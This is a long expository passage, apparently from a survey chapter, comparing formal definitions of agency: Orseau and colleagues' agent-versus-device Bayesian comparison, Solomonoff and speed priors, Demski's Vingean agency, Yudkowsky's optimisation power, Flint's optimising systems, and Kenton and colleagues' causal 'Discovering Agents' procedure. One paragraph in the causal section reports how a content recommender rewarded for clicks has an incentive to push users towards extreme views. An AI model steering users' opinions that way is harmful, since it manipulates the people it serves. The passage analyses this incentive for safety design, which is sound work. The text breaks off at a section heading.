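One way to avoid choosing a hypothesis class is to include every device that a computer could simulate. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for this purpose that gives each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight.

This mixture predicts almost as well as the best program in it. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that works for any mixture. A weighted sum of probabilities is at least as large as any one of its terms, so the mixture assigns the record at least w(d) times the probability that program d assigned it. If we take logarithms, the mixture's score is worse than the program's by at most −log w(d). For a program 100 bits long, the mixture loses at most 100 bits more than the program in total, however long the record is.

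However, the set of all programs includes planners, which take a goal and return the best action. Orseau and colleagues call such a program an interpreter for agents. If the planner is c bits long, then any agent hypothesis whose goal takes ℓ bits to state has a matching device of about ℓ + c bits that makes the same predictions. If the observer also weights goals by their length, M_device is at least M_agent divided by 2 to the power of c, so the agent description has an advantage of at most c bits, however purposeful the system is.

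The device description's lead over the agent description has no such limit. Suppose that c is 1,000 bits, and that the triangle always takes a shortest path but moves sideways first whenever sideways and upwards are equally good. The agent hypothesis gives each of the two moves a probability of one half. A program that combines the planner with the rule "sideways first" predicts the move with certainty and saves one bit each time. After a little over a thousand such choices, the device description is ahead and its lead keeps growing, even though the triangle has never made a mistake in pursuing its goal. With this prior and a long enough record, any regular habit that the goal doesn't explain makes a system count as a device.

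The length of a program also depends on the programming language. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that different languages give different priors and predictions, though the predictions converge as the data increase. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) treats the choice of language as a problem only for short sequences. Orseau and colleagues write that the bias of the prior quickly vanishes with evidence.

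That is true of predictions, but not always of the odds between agent and device. If the best goal and the best program give the same probabilities from some point on, each new observation multiplies both mixtures by the same amount and the odds stop changing. The odds can never favour an agent by much in a language with a built-in planner, where c is close to zero, but they could favour one enormously in a language without a planner. Two observers using these languages could therefore keep disagreeing forever about whether the triangle is an agent, even while they agree about what it will do next.

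The paper also suggests using Solomonoff's prior for goals, which would amount to inferring the rewards of AIXI, a theoretical agent that acts optimally under a Solomonoff prior over environments. The agent mixture would then also depend on the choice of language, possibly more strongly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI behave very badly, and no known theorem limits the effect to a constant.

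No real observer can use the universal prior, because no program can compute it. Sterkenburg presents the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no alternative could be both computable and universal. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, a second program can run the first and always output a bit to which the first gave a probability of at most one half. The first program never learns to predict the resulting sequence, although a computer can generate it. So every real observer fails to learn to predict some sequences that a computer can generate, and the choice of hypothesis class matters again.

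### Charging for computation

Solomonoff's prior ignores how long a program takes to run, so a program that needs a billion years for each prediction has the same weight as a fast one of the same length. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *speed prior* as a more practical alternative. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) explains that it resembles Solomonoff's prior but takes into account how long each program has been running. Doubling the running time halves a program's weight, as does adding one bit to its length.

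This increases the penalty for describing an agent as a device. A crude planner that checked every sequence of fifty moves in the grid world would have to check 2 to the power of 100 sequences, so its running time alone would add about 100 bits. A more efficient planner would add fewer, but the device description can now be penalized much more, relative to the agent description, than the planner's length would suggest.

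The speed prior also creates the opposite problem. Agent hypotheses require planning too, but the method doesn't penalize them for it. If every device also behaves optimally for some goal, everything may start to look like an agent. McGregor and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy there is some combination of goal and environment for which it is the only optimal policy. The combination can be trivial, such as one in which the system believes that doing anything other than what it does would make success impossible. They regard this as a challenge for detecting agents by Bayesian comparison.

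Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising goals more heavily for their length, for example by counting it twice. A goal that takes 20 bits to state would then have a weight of about one in a trillion instead of one in a million. This is a reasonable defence against trivial goals, which take about as long to state as the behaviour itself. But it also penalises complicated goals even when they best explain a system's behaviour, and the paper doesn't derive the factor of two.

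"Agents and Devices" also mentions a prior that depends on the observer's own computational limits and background knowledge. Someone with a good route planner can test a new destination with almost no computation, and so has reason to give hypotheses about goals a high prior probability. Someone with a detailed simulator of the triangle's circuits and no planner has reason to favor hypotheses about mechanisms. Given the same short record, these two observers might disagree about whether the triangle is an agent because they differ in what they can easily compute, even if both had thought of all the same hypotheses.

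Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that the original experiments used only small grid worlds, and propose a comparison that is easier to compute. They estimate how much more likely a policy is to come from picking a random reward and finding a near-optimal policy for it than from picking a policy at random. They generated 10,000 small decision problems with ten states and four actions, solved half of them, and trained a classifier to distinguish the solutions from random policies. The most useful feature was whether the policy stayed in the same state. This method takes much less computation than averaging over all devices, but it compares goals with chance instead of with mechanisms, so it doesn't test whether a simple rule could explain the behaviour.

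### The stone, the thermostat and the Go network

Orseau and colleagues discuss three of the five test cases informally. They classify the falling stone as a device because its path is far more probable under Newton's laws than under the goal of reaching the ground.

A thermostat is on the boundary between agent and device. Descriptions of it as following a rule and as pursuing a goal are about equally long and make the same predictions while the heater works normally, so more data from normal operation won't change the odds between them. Which side the thermostat falls on depends on the language the observer uses to write the two descriptions.

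"Agents and Devices" considers AlphaGo's policy network a strong candidate for an agent, because its goal can be described much more briefly than its weights. But this compares the lengths of two descriptions without calculating either mixture. To calculate M_agent, the observer would need to know the best move in each position, which nobody can find by searching Go to the end. In practice the observer would have to rely on its own judgement or another strong program, so the odds would depend on how well the observer or that program plays.

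Whether the network is better described as an agent or a device also depends on how many moves are recorded. Suppose its weights take 100 million bits to list, and that someone who knows them can predict each move 3 bits better than someone who knows only the goal. The bits saved exceed the length of the list after about 33 million moves, so the agent description is better for a few games and the device description is better for a million.

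### Small choices and lucky rocks

Kenton and colleagues read the method as defining an agent as a system whose behaviour an observer can compress using an objective. They raise two objections. The first is that some systems have too few options. If a mouse makes a single choice between left and right, its behaviour already takes only one bit to describe, so citing a goal cannot shorten the description.

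A longer record doesn't necessarily help distinguish an agent from a device. Suppose the mouse faces the same choice a hundred times, the cheese is always on the right, and the mouse always goes right. With the grid world's formulas adapted to two actions, the device mixture and the agent mixture both give this record a probability of 1/101. P(agent) therefore stays at one half, and it would still be one half after a million trials with the same outcome.

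Varied situations help more. Suppose the mouse faces twenty mazes that all look different, with the cheese on the left in ten and on the right in ten, and it finds the cheese every time. An observer that treats each maze as a new situation has to guess each time what a device will do, so its device mixture gives the record a probability of about one in a million. The agent mixture gives it 1/21, so the odds are about 50,000 to 1 for an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make the same point about a related measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, where they note that a larger decision problem offers more opportunity to see evidence of a goal.

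But if the devices are also told which side the smell of cheese is coming from, they have only two situations to learn, and the odds fall to about 6 to 1. So varied data can distinguish a goal from a long list of responses, but they are much worse at distinguishing it from a short rule such as "go towards the smell". This answers the first objection for mice in many mazes, but not for the thermostat.

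The second objection is that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may count an accidentally optimal system as an agent, such as the rock that happens to fit the pipe. Suppose rocks come in a thousand sizes. A device hypothesis that contains no information about this rock gives its size a probability of 1/1,000. An agent hypothesis with the goal of blocking the pipe picks out that size and, with the allowance for error, gives it a probability of 1/2. The odds are 500 to 1 in favour of an agent, before any penalty for stating the goal.

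The mistake comes partly from giving "agent" and "device" equal priors. Among a thousand rocks in a stream, one would be expected to fit the agent description by luck, and people notice that one. An observer that took this into account would start with a much lower prior for "agent".

Watching the rock block the same pipe for a year wouldn't correct the mistake, because "it stays the same size" and "it keeps the water back" predict the same thing every day. Trying the rock in pipes of other widths would correct it, because the goal predicts a different size for each pipe and the rock's size never changes. The observer may have to intervene, since different pipes may never turn up by themselves. Kenton and colleagues build their own definition on this idea, asking whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate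 true goals from ones that only predict well in the situations tested.

It is harder to settle whether the trained policy with frozen weights is better described as an agent or a device, even with an intervention. Suppose it has reached the magenta balloon from every starting point, and someone then swaps the effects of "left" and "right", so that it starts going the wrong way. If an observer assumes that the policy knows how the controls work, the goal of reaching the balloon now predicts its moves badly. But the general formalism allows the agent's model of its environment to be wrong, so another observer could say that the policy still aims for the balloon and believes that the controls work as before, which fits the new behaviour perfectly. This belief becomes stranger as the record grows, because the policy still holds it after hundreds of moves in the wrong direction, when an agent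 that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule would have revised it.

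## Agents as systems that plan better than the observer

Orseau and colleagues' method requires the observer to work out an agent's best action before predicting what the agent will do. A weak chess player can't do this for a strong one, but can still predict with some confidence that the strong player will win.

Abram Demski's 2022 essay *Vingean Agency* treats planning better than the observer as one kind of agency. The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who discussed how hard it is to predict agents smarter than oneself.

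### Predicting the win but not the moves

The idea goes back to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he imagines the world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't tell the two apart by their moves, because his best guess for either player's next move is whichever one looks best to him. Believing that Kasparov is better doesn't change those guesses, but it does lead him to expect Kasparov to win.

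He also imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, yet he is sure they will arrive. He would be just as sure if they had started from another house. He only needs to know that the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough and knows the roads. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* applies the same idea to the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers gave up the ability to foresee its exact moves when they made it play better than they could, but they still knew it would try to win.

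One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay objects that nobody can predict a pinball's path either, though everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replies that someone could calculate this outcome from the probability of each bounce alone. The same kind of calculation doesn't work for the drive. If the car turned at random, with the probabilities the passenger gives to left, right and straight on, it would probably never reach the airport. The passenger expects to arrive because each turn the friend takes is evidence that the airport is that way.

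### The condition as an inequality

Demski describes an observer, Bob, who thinks that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. Bob expects Alice's actions to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. If U is Alice's utility function, this means:

E[U | Alice chooses] ≥ max E[U | plan a], over all plans a that Bob can find

Both sides use Bob's beliefs. Bob doesn't need to share Alice's goals, but he does need some idea of what they are.

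Alice's lead is the left side minus the right side. If Bob knows which plan Alice will choose and could carry it out himself, her lead can't be positive, because her plan is one of his options. So her lead can be positive only if Bob is unsure what she will do and treats her choice as evidence about what works.

This differs from Dennett's intentional stance, in which the observer attributes both beliefs and desires. Demski argues that Bob has little use for a separate model of Alice's beliefs. If she wants cheese and turns left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. One commenter replies that Bob may have seen evidence that Alice hasn't, in which case he needs to track her beliefs.

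### A chess position

Suppose Ines is watching a chess program in a position with four plausible moves. She knows that exactly one of them wins and the others lose, but not which is which. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. From the program's record, she thinks it finds the winning move nine times out of ten. (All these numbers are invented.)

Her own best plan is to pick one of the four moves at random, which has a 25% chance of winning. Letting the program choose has a 90% chance. She gives each move a 25% chance of being played, so her negative log likelihood is 1.39 for whichever move the program plays. If the program wins, her negative log likelihood for the win is only 0.11. Once the program has moved, her probability that its move wins rises from 25% to 90%.

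Now let Ines get better at chess while the program stays the same.

| What Ines can work out | Her best plan | Program's choice | Program's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four plausible moves | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Two of the four lose | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| The winning move | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| The winning move and the program's move | 1.00 | 1.00 or 0 | 0 or −1 |

The condition fails as soon as the observer can find the winning move herself, because she thinks the program might miss it. If she can also compute the program's move, she knows whether it will miss. If it won't, the two sides are equal and the inequality still holds, but she learns nothing from the program's skill that she couldn't learn from her own analysis. Demski concludes that Alice's Vingean agency vanishes if Bob becomes smarter than she is. Dennett's Martians, who can calculate everything people will do, would never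 see a person as ahead of them.

### Failing to predict and failing to plan

An observer who can predict everything a system does, and can do the same things, can plan at least as well by copying it. But an observer who plans better than a system may still be unable to predict it. For example, a grandmaster playing chess against a child doesn't know which mistake the child will make next. The child's planning lead over the grandmaster is negative, although the child is obviously trying to win.

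A commenter under *Belief in Intelligence* points out that someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. Although this resembles the drive to the airport, the thermostat does not plan better than the observer, because anyone with a thermometer and a switch could follow its rule and do just as well.

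The thermostat does have an advantage over someone who has to write a heating timetable a week in advance, since no fixed timetable would keep the room as close to 20°C. This advantage comes from temperature readings rather than skill, but Demski's condition counts advantages of either kind. To isolate planning ability, we would have to let the observer's plans use the same inputs as the system. The thermostat would then have no advantage over anyone who could understand its rule.

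AlphaGo's policy network would still have a lead over most people, who can see the whole board but can't find moves as good. It would have little or no lead over a strong amateur who plays about as well, and presumably a negative one over a top professional or the full AlphaGo program. It would also have no lead over someone who had the weights and a computer to run them on, even if that person barely knew the rules of Go. The network is a strong candidate for having a goal by Dennett's test and by Orseau and colleagues' informal one, but whether it is an agent by Demski's condition depends on the observer.

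### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky also proposed a way to measure how much a system achieves. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he counts the outcomes at least as good as the one that happened, divides by the number of possible outcomes, and takes minus the logarithm to base 2:

OP(x) = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as x / all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a system that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the system has exerted 2 bits of optimisation power. The essay also replaces the count with a *default distribution*, the probabilities of the outcomes if the system does nothing. Two bits then means an outcome at least as good had a one in four chance of happening anyway.

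The result depends heavily on how the observer sets up the problem. A commenter there imagines a robot that tidies a room. If the only outcomes are "tidy" and "untidy", and they count equally, the robot scores 1 bit. If the owner gives the room a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, it scores 11 bits. If the room instead contains ten objects, each of which could be in any of twenty places but belongs in only one, it scores 43 bits. And if the owner preferred the mess, the robot would score zero, because every outcome would be at least as good as a tidy room.

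An observer can also invent a preference after seeing the outcome. Any particular series of thirty coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, so it would count as 30 bits of optimisation by a mind that wanted exactly that series. Yudkowsky rules this out by requiring that stating the goal and the system's power shorten the total description of what happens, much as Dennett's compression test does. He also requires that there be no better description that leaves out optimisation. He calls this second requirement epistemic, because a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as moving parts without mentioning goals.

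The number doesn't have to shrink as the observer learns more. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter worries that nothing would be an optimiser to someone who knew everything. The reply is that the robot's 11 bits come from comparing the tidy room with what would have happened without the robot, not from uncertainty about the robot. Learning exactly how the robot works doesn't change that comparison, and becoming surer that the room would have stayed untidy raises the number. The owner could make the comparison experimentally by putting the robot in one of two identical messy rooms.

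That experiment would be harder to run on the friend who drives to the airport. The passenger expects to arrive, so that expectation can't serve as the default. The passenger has to imagine the trip without the friend's skill, but it isn't obvious whether that means a car that turns at random or one that never leaves the house. The passenger must also have already identified the friend as the optimiser to know what to leave out. So the measure is better at comparing known optimisers than at finding new ones.

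### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint tries to define optimisation without referring to anyone's expectations. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), an *optimising system* is one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it.

One example is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the current guess mid-run, the program still arrives at the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such a change. Similarly, a team building a house will rebuild a wall that someone knocks down at night. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

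Such a system still qualifies when an observer understands it completely. Someone who has read every line of the square root program will agree that it recovers from interference. The definition excludes the rock in the pipe, because the rock has no tendency to go back if someone pushes it out. A thermostat, together with its heater and room, qualifies because the room returns to the set temperature after someone briefly opens a window.

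Flint also accepts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a weak case of an optimising system, and compares it with the same valley plus a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stops there, while the robot lifts it over. Flint measures the difference by how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and treats goal-directed agents as a narrower class than optimising systems. A tree, for example, is an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent.

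A critical review posted under Flint's essay argues that what makes something an agent is its ability to learn which of many possible worlds it is in and steer any of them, and that the essay leaves this out. Without that requirement, the reviewer says, runaway global warming would count as optimising for a higher temperature. The criticism is right if the aim is to define goals, but Flint was trying to define something broader.

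The observer still has to make choices, such as the target and the time limit. Flint says that a satellite isn't an optimising system because it doesn't return to its orbit after a push. But if the target is "wreckage on the Earth's surface", a satellite low enough for the atmosphere to slow it probably qualifies. The time limit matters because every machine eventually wears out. Flint suggests specifying a limit or assuming an outside source of power.

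The choice of variables is harder to avoid. Daniel C (2025) explains in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* that the laws of physics are reversible, so two different exact states of a closed system can never become the same state. When a ball settles at the bottom of a valley, information about where it started survives in the slight warming of the air and ground. An observer who tracked every particle would find as many possible final states as initial ones. The range of possible states narrows only in a description that follows the ball and leaves out the heat.

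Daniel C tries to make the capacity for optimisation independent of anyone's beliefs. The example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules by watching them and opening a small door. The demon must record what it has done, so its free memory limits how much more it can sort. The amount of free memory shouldn't depend on what an observer believes about it. Daniel C therefore measures the memory's contents by the length of the shortest program that could produce them, instead of by an observer's probabilities. This still requires choosing a programming language and how finely to describe the physical state. The measure also doesn't identify what a system is trying to do, only how much it could do.

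### When someone cleverer comes along

One objection to Demski's condition is that a system can't stop being an agent because someone else became cleverer. For example, Kasparov didn't change when a programmer built a stronger chess computer.

A defender can reply that Vingean agency is a relation between a system and an observer. A system can stop being a Vingean agent without changing, which is no more puzzling than a girl ceasing to be taller than her brother because he has grown. "Kasparov plans better than Ines" is a fact about two people, and a third person who knew enough about both would have to agree with it, so it is observer-independent in the terms used here. "Kasparov is a Vingean agent" is observer-relative only because it doesn't mention whose plans his are being compared with.

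This reply works, but it implies that the condition can't be all that people mean by "agent". A parent who can do everything better than a small child still thinks the child wants things. Demski suggests that agency in general might be Vingean agency from *some* perspective. That would cover the child, and also the ants, since a naive observer can't explain how they find food.

However, almost anything has a lead over a sufficiently ignorant observer. Suppose an observer knows that the rock in the pipe is holding back the water, but has never measured the pipe and has to choose a replacement from a thousand sizes. The rock is certain to work, while the observer's best guess has a one in a thousand chance, so the rock counts as an agent relative to that observer.

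## Finding agents by causal experiments

An observer who has never measured the pipe may think the rock is an agent, but testing the rock in a wider pipe would correct the mistake.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., *Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) bases its definition of agency on experiments of this kind. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper presents this definition as one way of making Dennett's idea precise, since a system that acts for a reason should act differently when the reason no longer applies.

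### Two layers of variables

A *structural causal model* is a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and random noise. A *causal graph* has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An *intervention* replaces one of the equations. For example, a falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain, so the graph has no arrow from the barometer to the weather.

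Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse on an icy floor, in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The graph has an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

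This graph doesn't show whether the mouse is trying to get the cheese. The same arrows would fit a ball that a machine always rolls to the right. To find out, an experimenter has to change how the mouse's world works and see whether its habits change.

The paper therefore adds a second layer of variables. Each ordinary, or *object-level*, variable gets a *mechanism variable* that sets how it responds to its direct causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the iciness of the floor, which fixes the 0.75. The mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese usually is, which fixes the 0.9. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy.

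Suppose the experimenters put the mouse on the ice every day, and it learns from previous days. If they make the floor more slippery from now on, they are intervening on a mechanism, and the mouse has time to notice and adjust. Pushing the mouse to the left on one day, after it has finished learning, is an intervention on an object-level variable, and the mouse can't adjust its policy for that day. With several agents, some may know about a change while others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to such cases.

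### When the mouse should change direction

Let p be the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese by staying on course when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

P(cheese | right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With the original numbers, this is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. Choosing left gives the remaining 0.30.

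| Position follows choice (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.5 | any | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |

Changing only one of the numbers reverses the best choice, and changing both restores it. When p is 0.25, the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it aims for, so it should aim away from the cheese. A mouse that only followed the rule "go towards the smell" would still aim at the cheese. Orseau and colleagues' method does not easily distinguish that rule from a goal when given only a record of ordinary behaviour, but this experiment does.

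The experimenter has to make a change large enough to alter which choice is best. If p falls from 0.75 to 0.6, going right is still better, by 58% to 42%, so even a perfectly rational mouse would not change its behavior.

If the mouse does adapt as the table indicates, its policy depends on both the ice and where the cheese usually is. The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from each of those mechanisms to the policy. These arrows run opposite to the object-level ones, from the consequences of the choice back to the choice.

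### What the mouse is after

The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but presumably it doesn't care about ice. Kenton and colleagues distinguish the two with a *terminal* arrow, which marks something an agent values for its own sake.

An arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism is terminal if V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when W has no effect on anything else, but stops responding when V has no effect on anything. The experimenter tests these conditions with *structural mechanism interventions*, which set a variable's mechanism so that the variable ignores its direct causes. Setting p to 0.5 is an example, because the mouse's position then does not depend on its choice.

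The arrow from the cheese's usual place to the policy passes the first test automatically, since nothing in the model depends on whether the mouse gets the cheese. For the second test, the experimenter sets p to 0.5 and moves the cheese. The mouse now has no reason to change its policy, so the arrow is terminal.

The arrow from the ice to the policy fails the first test. If the experimenter sets q to 0.5, the mouse is equally likely to find cheese on either side. How slippery the floor is then no longer matters, because the mouse cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

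The second test rules out things that respond to the world without acting on it. Suppose a company fits a statistical model to its users' past clicks. If the users' behaviour changes, the fitted model will change too, even if nobody uses its predictions. The arrow from the users' behaviour to the model therefore fails the test, so the model isn't making a decision.

### From experiments to agents

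The full procedure starts from a list of object-level variables and their mechanisms.

1. Take each ordered pair of variables, hold all the others fixed and change the first. If this ever changes the second, draw an arrow from the first to the second.
2. For each arrow between two mechanisms, run the two tests and mark the arrow as terminal if it passes both.
3. Label a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow goes into its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow comes out of its mechanism. The other variables are chance variables.
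4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

The mouse's world has six variables and so thirty ordered pairs. Seven pairs get arrows: two between object-level variables, one from each of the three mechanisms to its own variable, and two into the policy. Only the arrow from the cheese's usual place to the policy is terminal, so the procedure labels the choice as a decision, the cheese as its utility and the position as a chance variable.

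This would take many trials in a larger world, because the first step may require trying every combination of values for the variables that the experimenter holds fixed. With twenty two-valued variables, there are 380 ordered pairs of variables, each with up to 262,144 combinations to try. Faster methods exist, but they need further assumptions. Tom Everitt, a co-author of Kenton and colleagues' paper, wrote in a discussion of it that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment. He thinks the experiment is valuable mainly because someone could run it in principle, which makes claims about agents more definite.

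Kenton and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to a content recommender. If its designers reward it for clicks, it has an incentive to push users towards extreme views, because that makes them easier to predict. Everitt and others had proposed rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. This design looked safe because its ordinary causal graph contains no path from the user's changed opinions to the reward. But if the company fitted the model to data on past users, the way users react to recommendations affects the model, which in turn affects the recommender's policy. The mechanised graph includes this path, which the ordinary graph omits.

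### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions. The most demanding assumption is that every agent acts optimally after any change to the mechanisms, which requires it to know about the change and work out its consequences. Agents must also break ties consistently. For example, when p is 0.5, the mouse's two choices are equally good, and a mouse that switched sides for no reason whenever the cheese moved would produce a false arrow.

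The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way, for example by making the mouse always end up on the side opposite the one it chose. Only the mechanisms of decisions may have incoming terminal arrows. Each connected group of decisions and utilities must belong to a single agent.

That last assumption fails when two agents want the same thing. In an *assistance game*, a human and a robot receive the same utility, but the human knows her own preferences while the robot has to infer them from what she does. In the paper's example, each makes two decisions, and terminal arrows run from the shared utility's mechanism to all four, so the procedure identifies one agent with four decisions. Treating the pair as a single agent, as people sometimes do with a close team, hides the fact that the robot can't see the preferences it is trying to satisfy.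 Kenton and colleagues consider the result a mistake and hope that future versions can tell such agents apart.

The procedure can also miss an agent whose choice affects its own utility only by influencing another agent's policy. Under weaker assumptions than the five, the procedure still finds every decision that meets certain conditions, but it may also produce false positives.

The proof assumes the system is a game between optimal players and shows that experiments would reveal the game. It doesn't guarantee sensible results for anything else, such as a mouse that learns slowly or has trouble telling 0.75 from 0.25.

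### One agent or two

Some reinforcement learning programs have two parts, an *actor* and a *critic*. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those estimates to choose an action. Kenton and colleagues treat the actor as aiming for the highest estimate, and the critic as aiming to match its estimates to the actual rewards.

In an invented example, the first action brings a reward of 5 and the second a reward of 3, and the critic has estimated both correctly. The actor chooses the first. An experimenter then swaps the two rewards while holding the critic's estimates fixed. The actor still chooses the first action because the critic's estimate for it is still 5, so there is no arrow from the rewards to the actor's policy. If the experimenter holds the actor fixed instead, the critic revises its estimate. The procedure finds two agents, and neither has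 the reward as its utility.

Now suppose the observer leaves out the critic and its estimates, and models only the action, the resulting state and the reward. The observer can no longer hold the estimates fixed, so when the rewards are swapped, the critic revises its estimates outside the model and the actor switches to the second action. The procedure therefore finds a single agent pursuing reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate, though the second is less detailed.

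Some simplifications are misleading. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that one apparently reasonable way to draw the system makes the critic its only agent. A standard analysis of that diagram implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, although in practice it is. The one-agent model built around the action gives the right answer.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, observe that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for that one-agent model. They supply an argument from the theory of causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple causal model faithfully represents a more detailed one. Any object, even a rock, acts optimally for a utility function that gives every outcome the same score. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least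 two settings of the other mechanisms, and a rock's behaviour is the same in all of them.

In the comments on his and his colleagues' post about the paper, Zachary Kenton says he expects simplifying a model to change how many agents there are, but not whether there are any. This can't hold for every simplification, because a model that contains only the mouse's choice has no consequences for the mouse to respond to, so the procedure finds no agent in it. For the procedure to find an agent, the model has to keep at least one thing that the choice affects and that matters to the agent.

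### Where the observer comes in

The procedure doesn't depend on how well the observer can predict or plan. Dennett's Martians could foresee every step the mouse takes, but if they ran the same experiments as Ines, they would draw the same arrows. So the mouse is still an agent to a cleverer observer, whereas under Demski's condition it could stop being one. The observer doesn't need a prior over possible goals either, because with enough trials anyone can see whether the mouse's policy changed.

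The result depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer a manufacturer builds from it, and whether its readings are correct. An observer who includes all three finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if the manufacturer read blueprints differently, or if people measured temperature on another scale. This observer therefore classifies the blueprint as a decision, correct readings as its utility, and the thermometer as a chance variable.

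A second observer leaves out the blueprint. A change of scale would still lead to a different thermometer, so the thermometer is now the decision. A third observer leaves out the readings and finds that the designer chooses the blueprint to get a certain kind of thermometer, which makes the thermometer the utility.

None of these observers has made a mistake. In the first model, the thermometer's mechanism is the way the manufacturer turns blueprints into thermometers, while in the second it is which thermometers get made. The claim "the thermometer is a decision" is observer-relative, because observers with all the same facts can disagree about it. It becomes observer-independent once it specifies the model, as in "the thermometer is a decision in a model that contains only the thermometer and its readings."

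*Discovering Agents* acknowledges this dependence. According to Abel and colleagues, the journal version describes the discovery of an agent as "relative to a frame", meaning a choice of variables. Its abstract, reprinted as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, says that the algorithm discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

An observer's purposes can matter indirectly. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include the aspects of the world that concern them, and modellers with different concerns will include different aspects.

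### The rock, the thermostat and the frozen policy

The falling stone and the rock in the pipe are not agents under this definition. Raising the ground would make the stone land sooner, but it wouldn't change how the stone falls. But if a plumber had chosen the rock to fit the pipe, they would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe, and the plumber and the rock together would count as an agent.

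Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends in the same way on whether the observer includes its designers in the system. An existing thermostat wouldn't adapt if its heater cooled the room, so it isn't an agent by itself. Its designers would have adapted, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

A trained policy with frozen weights generally isn't an agent by itself, but the policy together with its training is, because the policy would adapt to swapped controls only if it were trained again. Similarly, if the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, AlphaGo's existing policy network would still play for more territory, while a network trained under the new rules would learn to play for less.

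Kenton and colleagues stress that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Everitt extends the point to evolution. A spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so in Everitt's view it inherits its agency from the process that created it, as the thermostat does. Everitt distinguishes these cases from "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

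Including the creation process makes it less clear what the agent is. In a critique of the paper, Roman Leventov notes that most people think of an agent as a physical system, and that "a thermostat with its creation process" is an odd object. It may be more natural to say the designers are the agents and the thermostat is something they made. The procedure gives this result if the observer includes the designers' plans as a variable, because the plans then become the decision, like the thermometer's blueprint.

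Both answers about the frozen policy are useful, for different predictions. Its training explains why it reliably reaches the balloon in situations like those it trained on. But if someone has just swapped the controls and nobody intends to retrain it, knowing that training with the new controls would have produced a different policy doesn't help predict its next move. A frozen policy classed as "not an agent" also isn't necessarily harmless, because it can pursue a goal very effectively while its surroundings stay familiar.

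### What makes something a mechanism

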